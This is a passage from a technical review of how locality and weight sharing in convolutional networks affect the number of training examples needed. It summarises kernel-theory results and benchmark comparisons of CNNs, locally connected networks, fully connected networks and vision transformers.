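The kernel function K measures similarity, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ to fit the labels. Kernel regression also models very wide networks. With suitable scaling, each weight moves less during training as the width grows. In the infinite-width limit, gradient descent on the squared loss gives the same predictions as regression with the neural tangent kernel, which depends only on the architecture. This limit leaves out how networks learn filters, which matters in practice. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021) report in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* that the best convolutional kernels reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% for the best convolutional networks.

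The kernels of the three architectures compare different things:

- The kernel of an FCN compares whole images.
- The kernel of an LCN compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the other image, then averages over positions.
- The kernel of a CNN with pooling over all positions compares every patch with every patch of the other image.

A one-layer CNN without pooling, with a separate output weight at each position, has the same kernel as an LCN. Its random output weights at different positions are independent, so comparisons between different positions average to zero in a very wide network. In this one-layer theory, weight sharing therefore makes a difference only with pooling.

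### When the rule is any smooth function of a patch

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, calculated β for targets that apply one random function to every patch and add up the results. A number α describes how smooth the function is, with larger values for smoother functions. The exponent follows from three steps:

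1. Write the function as a sum of waves over the k entries of a patch. The number of waves with frequency up to F grows as F^k.
2. With N examples, the kernel learns roughly the N easiest waves, so it reaches the frequency F = N^(1/k).
3. The part of the target above frequency F has a size of about F^(−α), so the error is about N^(−α/k).

For an FCN, the patch is the whole image, so the exponent falls to α/d. An LCN has to learn each wave separately at each of the P positions, so its error is about (N/P)^(−α/k). Locality therefore changes the exponent, while weight sharing with pooling reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of P.

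The next table uses α = 3, the value for a target produced by a very wide rectifier network with random weights. The target depends on 3 by 3 patches of a 32 by 32 image, taken with a stride of one pixel, and we set all constants to 1.

| Learner | β | Examples for an error of 0.5 | Examples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 3 by 3 filters | 1/3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| LCN, 3 by 3 filters | 1/3 | 8,192 | 1,024,000 |
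| CNN, 5 by 5 filters | 3/25 | about 320 | about 215 million |
| FCN | 3/1,024 | about 10¹⁰³ | about 10³⁴¹ |

At an error of 0.5, giving up weight sharing increases the number of examples needed more than widening the filter from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 does, but at an error of 0.1 the wider filter increases it more. Comparing only the exponents leaves out a constant factor of 1,024, which is not negligible.

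The 5 by 5 row also shows that the learner's own filter size sets the rate. Sixteen of the 25 pixels are irrelevant, but the kernel doesn't exclude them, so it uses up examples on waves that involve them. If the learner's filter is smaller than the target's, the error stops falling at some positive value.

Favero and colleagues take the second step of the calculation from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. There are proofs of this step for inputs on a regular grid with simpler kernels, and a proof that the estimate is a lower bound when the learner uses the same kernel that generated the target. If the step holds, the exponent α/k is proven for inputs spread evenly over a cube with wrap-around edges. A second argument, for regression with a penalty that shrinks as N grows, gives a lower exponent that also doesn't depend on d. It treats the waves as Gaussian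 variables, which they are not.

Misiakiewicz and Mei prove a related result without these assumptions. They consider noisy labels and inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. With a suitable penalty, the error of the local kernel is at most a constant times a power of d/N. The exponent depends on the patch size and the smoothness of the target, but not on the image size. Pooling over all positions removes the factor d from the bound.

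In simulations by Favero and colleagues, mostly with inputs of nine entries, the exponents matched the predictions with a few hundred examples. The curves with and without weight sharing differed by the predicted constant factor. On CIFAR-10, error also fell faster for local kernels with smaller filters, which is evidence that filter size matters for real images too.

### Deep kernels adapt to the scale of the target

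A deep convolutional kernel can avoid needing the extra examples that an oversized filter would otherwise require. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied deep networks with non-overlapping patches and no pooling. Each unit in the first layer depends on one patch, each unit in the next on a group of neighbouring patches, and so on up to the whole input. The kernel learns functions of small groups first, so the rate at which its error falls with more examples depends on the smallest of these groups that contains all the inputs the target function depends on.

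In the simplest version of the theory, each patch has two entries and norm 1, so a single angle describes it. An input with 1,024 entries has 512 angles. If the target depends on four neighbouring angles within one group and has one finite derivative (in the mean-square sense), the proven bound falls with the number of examples N as N^(−0.29) for the deep kernel and as N^(−0.004) for a fully connected one. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many examples with the deep kernel and about 10⁷⁷ times as many with the fully connected one. If the target depends on all 512 angles together, the bound falls at the slower rate for both kernels.

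The relevant angles have to be close together. A product of the first and last angles counts as a function of the whole input, because no smaller group contains both. Wang and Wu's result for distant entries relied on a network learning weights that pick out those entries, whereas a kernel's features are fixed.

Cagnetta and colleagues also show that a hierarchical architecture does not by itself make a target learnable. If the target is the output of a very wide deep CNN with random weights, no method's error can fall faster than N^(−3/512) in the example above. They conclude that such targets are poor models of photographs, which networks do learn. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), includes both papers and also covers data built from sub-features according to a simple grammar. Diffusion models, which generate new data, can learn such a grammar from a number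 of examples that grows only polynomially with the input dimension.

One limitation of the deep theory is that it leaves out pooling. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 and got 62% accuracy with overlapping patches and pooling, and 53% without them. They consider these results reasonably close, but the gap may include part of the benefit of translation invariance.

### Polynomials of low degree

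The ranking can reverse when the rule within a patch is simpler than an arbitrary smooth function. Misiakiewicz and Mei calculated how many examples kernel regression needs to learn a polynomial whose terms multiply entries from the same patch, with the same coefficients at every position. The inputs are again random rows of +1 and −1, and each patch starts one entry after the previous one.

The results follow from counting products of ℓ input entries. If the entries can come from anywhere in the input, there are on the order of d^ℓ products. If they must lie in one patch, there are d choices for the first entry and about k for each of the others, which gives d·k^(ℓ−1). Pooling over all positions treats shifted copies of a product as one, which divides either count by d. The table sets constants to 1, with d = 1,024 and k = 9. The theorems are for large d and k, so the numbers only illustrate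 the scaling.

| Kernel | Examples needed | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | d^ℓ | 1,048,576 | 1.07 billion |
| Global, with pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Local | d·k^(ℓ−1) | 9,216 | 82,944 |
| Local, with pooling | k^(ℓ−1) | 9 | 81 |

Pooling saves a factor of 1,024 in both columns. Locality saves a factor of (d/k)^(ℓ−1), which is about 114 for degree 2 and 13,000 for degree 3. Locality therefore saves more than pooling for the cubic target but less for the quadratic one.

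With d = 30, patches of ten entries and a cubic target, locality should reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of only 9, and pooling by a factor of 30. In simulations of this case, the kernels ranked as predicted, and the global kernel with pooling needed fewer examples than the local kernel without pooling. Pooling over windows of five positions gave an intermediate saving.

Misiakiewicz and Mei then reversed the sign of the target's terms at every other position. The unpooled kernels learned the new target as easily as the original, but the kernels with pooling over all positions could not learn it however many examples they were given. Those kernels give an image and its shifted copies the same output.

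### What symmetry saves without locality

If a target does not change when its input shifts, each training image also provides the labels for all its shifted copies. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, quantified this saving for any group of pixel reorderings. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, averaging a kernel over the group reduces the number of examples needed by a factor that approaches the size of the group as the sample size N grows.

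The proof compares the number of independent polynomials of each degree with the number that the group leaves unchanged. As the degree grows, the unchanged share tends to one over the size of the group, but it can be much larger at low degrees. For example, the group of all reorderings of ten pixels has 3,628,800 members, but the unchanged share of linear functions is 1/10, because only multiples of the sum of the pixels are unchanged under every reordering. The full saving therefore appears only when there are enough examples to learn polynomials of high degree. A similar saving applies to targets that are only approximately unchanged under a set of small deformations.

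If the only other assumption is that the target can't change faster than some fixed rate, the bound falls as N^(−2/(d+1)) with or without shift symmetry. For d = 1,024, halving the bound takes about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many examples. The 1,024 shifts of a 32 by 32 image would reduce a requirement of 10¹⁵⁴ examples to 10¹⁵¹. Bietti and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate of decrease under their assumptions, so symmetry alone cannot make such a target practical to learn.

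Symmetry also saves examples when networks learn their filters. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) studied targets that apply one unknown full-size filter to P shifted copies of a Gaussian input, followed by a polynomial. They counted the examples that stochastic gradient descent needs before a learned filter has a fixed correlation with the true one. If the polynomial has no terms below degree 3 (in a suitable basis), it needs on the order of d² examples with weight sharing and P·d² without it, up to logarithms. With d = 1,024 and P = 16, this is about 1 million examples compared with 17 million.

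An unshared network trained on all P shifted copies of each example needed as few new examples as a network with weight sharing, but more computation per example. Waber and colleagues require P to grow more slowly than √d. Their filters are not local, so their result isolates the benefit of symmetry from that of locality.

### A network that learns one filter

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, varied both properties in networks that learn their filters. Each input has D features at each of P positions, like a deep layer of a CNN with few positions and many channels. The features are Gaussian. Different features are independent, but the same feature at two positions has correlation c.

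A "teacher" network defines the target. It applies one filter, which spans a few neighbouring positions, at every position with wrap-around, then passes each response through a smooth S-shaped function and adds up the results. The labels may contain noise. The "student" is either a CNN of the same form or an LCN with a separate filter at each position, and its filters are at least as wide as the teacher's. Training uses each example for one gradient step and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

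When D is large and P is fixed, the error depends only on a small set of inner products, those of the student's filters with one another and with the teacher's. Mori and Weber derived differential equations for these inner products, and the solutions closely matched simulations with D = 1,000.

#### Uncorrelated positions

If c = 0 and the two students start from matching states, the LCN follows the same error curve as the CNN, exactly P times more slowly. With four positions, the LCN needs 4,000 examples to reach the error that the CNN reaches after 1,000. All four positions contribute to updating the CNN's single filter, while each LCN filter is updated only from its own position. Earlier results gave this factor only as a bound or a rate, but here it holds throughout training, even with large learning rates. With random starting weights, it holds up to fluctuations that vanish as D grows.

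Locality saves fewer examples than weight sharing. A CNN whose filter is as wide as the teacher's needs on the order of D examples, and one with a wider filter needs on the order of D log D. Mori and Weber found these rates by solving the equations numerically, so they are not a theorem.

The logarithm comes from a plateau in training. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can reproduce the teacher by using any one of its three positions and setting the other weights to zero. Early in training, it learns a mixture that is symmetric from left to right, and the error stops falling. Random initial weights favour one side by about 1/√D, and this imbalance grows exponentially with the number of examples divided by D. The imbalance reaches a size of about 1 after a number of examples proportional to D ln D, and the error then drops quickly.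 Increasing D from a thousand to a million doubles ln D, so the plateau becomes only twice as long relative to D.

#### Correlated positions and noisy labels

The exact speed-up disappears when the positions are correlated. In a simulation without label noise, with c = 0.5 and the same learning rate for both students, the LCN even learned faster than the CNN.

With noisy labels and a constant learning rate η, the error never reaches zero, because each new label pushes the filters slightly away from the correct values. If the noise has variance σ² and T measures the size of the teacher's weights, the remaining error of the CNN for small η is

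(ησ²/π) · [ P/√(1+2T) + P(P−1)c/√((1+T)² − T²c²) ].

The LCN has only the first term in the brackets. With P = 6, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the bracket is 11.2 for the CNN and 3.5 for the LCN, so the CNN's remaining error is about 3.2 times the LCN's. An error in a shared filter affects every position. When the inputs at those positions are similar, the errors in the responses tend to have the same sign and add up. The errors of separate filters are independent, so they partly cancel.

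This comparison uses the same learning rate η for both students, which puts the CNN at a disadvantage. The remaining error is proportional to η, and the CNN can use a lower η because it collects updates from all positions. Mori and Weber therefore also chose the best constant learning rate for each student and each length of training. For every positive correlation they tested, the LCN had the lower error in short training runs and the CNN in long ones.

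By their approximate formula, the CNN overtakes the LCN after about 4.1 × c × D examples when there are four positions, each filter covers one position, σ = 1 and T = 1. For c = 0.5 and D = 1,000, this is roughly 2,000 examples. The LCN leads early partly because its error before training is lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.5 for the CNN in this example. The CNN starts with a higher error because the outputs of a random shared filter at correlated positions also add up.

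In most of these calculations, the correlation is the same for every pair of positions, whereas in photographs it falls with distance. Training also never reuses an example, so the results leave out memorisation, which might be easier for a network with P times as many weights.

### Sharing weights without equivariance

A network can share weights without being translation equivariant. Suppose every hidden unit uses the same 1,024 weights, but each unit assigns them to the pixels in its own fixed random order. Shifting the image then changes the outputs irregularly instead of shifting them. Behboodi and Cesa prove that, with average pooling, this network has the same generalisation bound as one with full-size convolutional filters.

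The result holds for any fixed scheme where each shared weight contributes a pattern of norm 1 to each unit and different weights have perpendicular patterns within a unit. Other schemes can have larger bounds. For example, if one weight fills all 1,024 pixels of a unit, the norm of the unit's weights is 32 times the size of that weight. The argument extends to local filters, so a 3 by 3 filter keeps the factor √(O/P) even if its nine weights change places from one position to the next.

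These bounds hold for every distribution of images and labels, including those without any symmetry, so they cannot be smaller just because the network's symmetry matches the task. Equivariance helps when the data have the symmetry, because the equivariant network can then fit them while the scrambled one may not. Building in the wrong symmetry can make learning impossible, as it does for the target with alternating signs.

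### Why the rankings differ

Counting the unknown numbers that each architecture has to learn removes much of the disagreement. The table gives these counts for four kinds of target, leaving out constants. F is the highest frequency that the learner has to resolve.

| Rule to learn | FCN | LCN | CNN | Saving from locality | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter, summed over separate patches | Pk | Pk | k | none | P |
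| Pattern hidden in one of P separate patches | P²k | Pk | k | P | P |
| Cubic polynomial of overlapping patches | d³ | dk² | k² | (d/k)² | d |
| Smooth function of overlapping patches | F^d | d·F^k | F^k | F^(d−k)/d | d |

In every row, sharing saves a factor equal to the number of positions, because it replaces a separate rule for each position with a single rule. In the last two rows, patches move one entry at a time, so P = d. Locality saves anywhere from nothing to an exponential factor, depending on how fast the number of unknowns grows with the number of entries a rule can involve. Lahoti and colleagues' lower bounds correspond to the second row, where the two savings are equal.

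The count also explains why Mori and Weber found a small effect of locality. Their student already has the right non-linear function and has to learn only one linear filter. Doubling the filter's width just doubles the number of unknown weights, and the plateau adds a logarithm. In the calculation by Favero and colleagues, the non-linear function is also unknown, and every extra pixel multiplies the number of waves to learn.

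Norm-based bounds give a third ranking because they limit the size of the weights rather than the number of unknowns. At equal norms, local filters lower both the bound for one layer with average pooling and Galanti and colleagues' bound for deep networks, but neither bound requires weight sharing. Such bounds leave out the main benefit of sharing, which is that examples from one position help the network at all the others.

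For photographs, the form of the rule within a patch is unknown, but measured learning curves offer some evidence. Favero and colleagues cite exponents between 0.3 and 0.5 for the best networks on ImageNet. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the exponent 2/(d+1) for a target with limited slope and shift symmetry would be about 0.00001. Symmetry and limited slope therefore can't explain the measured exponents by themselves. Locality could explain them, as could other kinds of structure, such as labels that depend on only a few directions in the space of images.

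## Do image models without built-in locality need more data in practice?

Image models that lack both locality and weight sharing need much more data. In the experiments below, fully connected networks (FCNs) trained only on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 1.7 to 3.7 times as many errors as convolutional networks (CNNs). This range covers the comparisons in which both networks or neither used augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts and flips). Models that have only locality or only weight sharing often come much closer to a CNN, and transformers that treat every pixel separately have done better than versions with small patches.

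Experiments like these can test three claims. The first is that locality reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, which should be visible when networks are compared across several training set sizes. The second is that locality raises final accuracy, in which case the advantage should remain even when more images would barely help. The third is that good accuracy is impossible without locality, which a single accurate network without built-in locality would disprove.

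A fair comparison would use the same images and augmentation, equal computation and equally careful tuning, so that only locality or weight sharing differs. These conditions are hard to meet together, because removing locality usually adds weights, computation or both. Tuning can also decide the result, as the choice of learning rates did when Mori and Weber compared CNNs with locally connected networks (LCNs).

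### Changing only locality or weight sharing

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, compared a deep and a shallow CNN, each with an LCN and an FCN that had the same layers and units. The deep CNN has eight layers of 3 by 3 filters, the shallow one has a single layer of 9 by 9 filters, and both end in two fully connected layers. All the networks used the same augmentation and the same set of tuning options.

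The table gives test accuracies in per cent, after 400 passes through the training images for the deep networks and 4,000 for the shallow ones. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.

| Data and network | CNN | LCN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 88.8 | 86.1 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 87.1 | 85.9 | 78.6 |
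| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.7 | 58.6 | 36.6 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 62.5 | 62.0 | 51.4 |
| SVHN, deep | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.5 |
| SVHN, shallow | 93.4 | 94.0 | 91.8 |

In every row, accuracy fell more from LCN to FCN than from CNN to LCN. Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of convolutions comes from local connections. However, the experiment always removed weight sharing before locality, so it only shows how much locality matters to a network without weight sharing. The effect could differ in a network that still shares its weights.

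The size of the difference also depends on the design and the training time. The deep FCN has 256 million weights, the deep CNN has 1.45 million, and the shallow CNN has 138 million. On CIFAR-10, the shallow CNN led the shallow FCN by 11.4 percentage points after 400 passes and by 8.4 after 4,000.

Neyshabur used only the full training sets, so we have to estimate how many examples each restriction saves. Suppose error falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5, the range given earlier for the best networks on ImageNet. To match the deep CNN on CIFAR-10, the deep FCN would then need 10 to 46 times as many images, and the LCN 1.5 to 2.1 times as many. For the shallow networks, the FCN would need about 3 to 5 times as many. These figures are rough because the exponent may differ between architectures.

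The estimate for weight sharing is far below P, the number of positions, which is the factor the theory predicts for simple targets. One possible reason is augmentation, because shifted copies of an image give an LCN some of the information that weight sharing would provide. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) tests this explanation with residual networks that differ only in weight sharing. The table again gives test accuracies in per cent.

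| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.3 | 59.2 | 38.6 | 63.5 |
| LCN | 80.9 | 49.8 | 29.6 | 46.7 |
| LCN, 16 shifted copies of each image per batch | 85.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | not tested |
| LCN, filters averaged across positions after each batch | 87.4 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 61.7 |

Shifted copies recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and averaging the filters recovered nearly all of it. Weight sharing still mattered with more data. The LCN fell further behind on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. This may be because ImageNet's images are larger, so an LCN has to learn separate filters for many more positions.

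Lahoti and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 500 examples of their artificial task, in which a pattern is hidden in one patch, and searched for the best learning rates each time. With 10 or 20 patches, LCNs needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as CNNs to reach a similar error, close to the predicted factor of P. By extrapolation, FCNs would have needed far more than LCNs.

Weight sharing can also become more important as learning progresses. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), artificial data follow a hierarchy of rules, and the loss falls in steps as a network learns higher levels. An LCN, which doesn't share weights, matched a CNN for the first two steps, then fell behind. After that, its loss curve matched a transformer's up to a constant factor in the number of training steps.

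### Shuffling the pixels

Another test keeps the network the same but applies one random reordering of the pixels to every training and test image. The reordering can be reversed, so no information is lost, but neighbouring pixels in the shuffled image come from unrelated places in the original. Like the rotations discussed earlier, the reordering does not change the expected accuracy of an FCN with random initial weights.

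Ivan (2019) ran this test without augmentation in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*. The CNN resembled VGG16, a standard network with 3 by 3 filters, and the FCN consisted of the CNN's last layers. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Data | CNN, original | CNN, shuffled | FCN, original | FCN, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
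| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On shuffled images, the CNN did worse than the FCN on all three data sets, so local filters helped only when they matched the arrangement of the pixels.

This is a problem for any explanation based only on the size of the bound. Shuffling does not change the number of weights in the CNN, the number of pixels that each filter reads, or the overlap between patches. The factor √(O/P) in the one-layer bound stays the same, as does the effect of the kernel sizes in the peeling bound for deep networks. Shuffling does change how well a network with weights of a given size can fit the labels, and how similar the patches are to one another. The shuffled patches would probably also lack the low-dimensional structure that Liang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10.

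The test can't separate the effect of locality from that of translation equivariance. If an image is shifted and then shuffled, the result is not a shifted copy of the shuffled original, so shuffling also removes the reason for using the same filter everywhere.

Ivan also tried partial shuffles. When each pixel could swap only with pixels in a limited neighbourhood, the CNN's accuracy fell quickly as the neighbourhood grew. Accuracy also fell considerably when Ivan cut the images into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rearranged the blocks, even though most neighbouring pixels stayed together, so the CNN must also have used the arrangement of larger parts.

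On fully shuffled CIFAR-10 images, a network with two layers of more widely spread filters reached 62%, slightly more than the FCN. Each of its 4 by 4 filters sampled pixels four positions apart, so it spanned 13 by 13 pixels. Covering a wider area can help when related pixels are far apart.

### Vision transformers and the size of the training set

The best-known evidence that models with less built-in structure need more data comes from the vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts the image into separate patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In the attention layers, each token can receive information from every other token, with learned weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Between these layers, a small network processes each token separately.

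A ViT has some of the same restrictions as a CNN. It uses the same weights for every patch, and it processes the pixels of a patch together from the start. But after that first step, nothing in the architecture favours nearby patches over distant ones, and the model has to learn where the patches lie relative to one another.

In the ViT experiments, models were pre-trained on datasets of three sizes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy in per cent. Both models use 16 by 16 patches, and the large one has about 3.6 times as many weights.

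| Pre-training data | Images | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 |

Large CNNs did better than the transformers when pre-trained on ImageNet alone, but the transformers overtook them when pre-trained on larger collections. With 303 million images and some additional techniques, the large ViT reached 87.8% accuracy and the best comparable CNN reached 87.5%. Pre-training the ViT took about one fifteenth as much computation.

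Training on subsets of the largest collection tested more directly how many examples each model needs. A ViT with 32 by 32 patches did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used a similar amount of compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal. The training settings were the same for every subset, with no extra regularisation for the small ones. This avoids uneven tuning, but it may put the ViT at a disadvantage, because the models that overfit most would gain most from regularisation.

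Later training methods removed part of the disadvantage. A base-sized ViT with 16 by 16 patches trained only on ImageNet now reaches about 82 to 83% accuracy, up from 77.9% in 2020, with the same number of images and the same patch size. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes later work in which modern training also brought ResNets to an accuracy similar to transformers'. The 2020 crossover between 9 and 90 million images is therefore not a fixed property of the two architectures.

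Plain transformers can still perform poorly on small data sets. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) compares models on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Reducing the patches of a base-sized ViT from 16 by 16 to 4 by 4 pixels raised the number of tokens per image from four to 64 and multiplied the computation by 12.8. The model still performed worse than hybrid models, which combine transformer and convolutional layers.

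With enough data and computation, convolutional layers may not improve accuracy. In the 2020 experiments with 303 million images, placing part of a ResNet in front of a small ViT slightly improved accuracy for the same computation. For the large ViT after 14 passes through the data, accuracy on ImageNet was 87.12% with or without the ResNet. For large models, this result does not support the claim about final accuracy.

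### Fully connected networks with 12 million images

A ViT still has patches and shared weights. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are FCNs and have neither, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
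| FCN, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| FCN, augmentation and longer training | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| Larger FCN, pre-trained on 12 million images | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 43.3 |
| ResNet18, no pre-training | 93.2 | 75.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

Without pre-training, the FCNs were far less accurate than the ResNet18 on all four data sets. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the larger FCN was slightly more accurate than the ResNet18 on three of them. This refutes the claim that good accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires locality or weight sharing. However, it does not show that the FCN learns as efficiently, because the FCN was pre-trained on 240 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, while the ResNet18 had no pre-training.

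On ImageNet, the pre-trained FCN reached only 43.3% accuracy. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised this to 51.5%, still 18 points below the ResNet18. The improvement suggests that the FCN was less accurate on objects away from the centre of the image, as one would expect without weight sharing.

Augmentation had an unusually large effect. A smaller FCN trained on 12 million images without augmentation reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4% for the FCN trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues argue that augmentation not only enlarges the data set but also teaches the network which changes to an image leave its label unchanged. An experiment that trains an FCN with heavy augmentation therefore gives the network some prior knowledge about images.

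They also measured how fast the error on CIFAR-100 fell as pre-training used more images, and found an exponent of about 0.35. The theory for arbitrary smooth targets gave an exponent of 3/1,024 for an FCN on a 1,024-pixel image. The two numbers measure different things, since the experiment involved pre-training, augmentation and learned features, but the difference is so large that arbitrary smooth functions look like a poor model of the labels of photographs. The best use of a fixed amount of computation for FCNs also favoured data. The ideal number of examples grew as the computation to the power 0.65, against about 0.5 for transformers.

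### One token per pixel

Smaller patches make a ViT less local but a CNN more local. Grouping neighbouring pixels into patches is the only way a ViT's architecture builds in locality. If each patch is a single pixel, the ViT has no built-in locality, although all pixels still share the same weights.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, trained image models without built-in locality. Each pixel's position code started out random, so the models initially had no information about which pixels were neighbours. The table compares their accuracies, in per cent, with those of models of the same size that use 2 by 2 patches. The researchers reduced the resolution of the ImageNet images.

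| Data | Model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | tiny | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | small | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet | small | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet | base | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet | large | 75.6 | 76.9 |

Single pixels did better in every row. The CIFAR-100 results are the more surprising ones, because they rely on only 50,000 training images and no pre-training. Built-in locality is therefore not necessary for good accuracy, even on a small data set. (Training may still lead the model to pay more attention to nearby pixels.)

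Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier result of 72.6% on CIFAR-100 for a larger model with 2 by 2 patches. Their own small model with the same patches reached 83.7%, so the training method changed the result by 11 points, several times the difference between patches and pixels.

The comparison also involves unequal computation. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 single-pixel tokens but only 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so each attention layer compares 16 times as many pairs when the tokens are single pixels. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, the result reversed. With 196 tokens, a model can process a 224 by 224 image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or a 14 by 14 image pixel by pixel. The single-pixel version performed worst because the smaller image kept so little detail. At a fixed computational budget, patches are useful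 because they allow the model to use a higher-resolution image.

In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to full-size ImageNet pictures. DeiT is a ViT with an improved training method. Adventurer replaces attention with an operation that processes the tokens in sequence and needs less computation, which made it possible to use 50,176 tokens per image. The columns give percentage accuracy on ImageNet for patch sizes from 16 by 16 pixels down to a single pixel.

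| Model and image size | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, 64 by 64 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| Adventurer, 128 by 128 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Adventurer, 224 by 224 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to information lost when the model compresses large patches into tokens. More computation could also explain it, since the last column uses 256 times as many tokens as the first. Most of the improvement comes from shrinking large patches to medium-sized ones. The final step, from 2 by 2 patches to single pixels, removes the remaining locality and adds only 0.1 to 0.5 points. At this amount of data, that last bit of locality seems to make little difference. All these models learned from the same 1.28 million images, so the results don't show how the comparison would change with fewer.

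The lack of built-in locality does not fully explain the poor results of FCNs on ImageNet. Without pre-training, the single-pixel DeiT reached 81.3% on 64 by 64 images, while Bachmann and colleagues' FCN reached 31.7% on images of the same size. Neither model has built-in locality, so the roughly 50-point difference must come from weight sharing, attention, the training method or the amount of computation.

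Nguyen and colleagues also found a much larger loss when they shuffled the pixels of ImageNet pictures before cutting them into 16 by 16 patches for a base-sized ViT. The model still applied the same weights to every patch, but a given entry in one patch no longer had the same relation to its neighbours as in another. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6% when almost all pixels had moved. It fell only to 77.5% when about 80% had moved, so keeping the remaining pixels in place avoided most of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the full shuffle is so harmful because it removes the benefit of weight sharing as well as locality.

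This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where LCNs did well with locality and no weight sharing. Either restriction can make up for much of the loss of the other, at least on some data sets. Adding locality to an FCN will then help a lot, while adding it to a transformer with shared weights may not help at all.

### How much can a network learn from small patches alone?

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, instead made locality stricter. An ordinary deep CNN combines information from the whole image. Their BagNets replace many of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so that each output of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch. The network computes a score for each class from every patch and averages the scores over the image, so the patches' positions don't affect the result.

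A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of images. With 17 by 17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, similar to AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. VGG-16, which has no such limit, reached 90.1%.

Small patches therefore contain most of the information needed for this task, which helps explain why a network with local filters can still fit the labels. Some of that information comes from how people take photographs. BagNets recognised the tench, a fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for the camera.

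Ordinary CNNs may rely on similar cues. Brendel and Bethge scrambled test images into textures that kept local patterns but not overall shapes. People find many of these images hard to recognise, but VGG-16 had the right class among its top five for 79.4% of them. When parts of an image were more than about 30 pixels apart, hiding one barely changed the effect of hiding another on VGG-16's scores. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

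Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on all of ImageNet and did not compare smaller training sets, so their experiments did not test whether locality reduces the number of examples needed. With the full training set, accuracy rose with patch size, and the unrestricted VGG-16 did better still.

### Larger filters in convolutional networks

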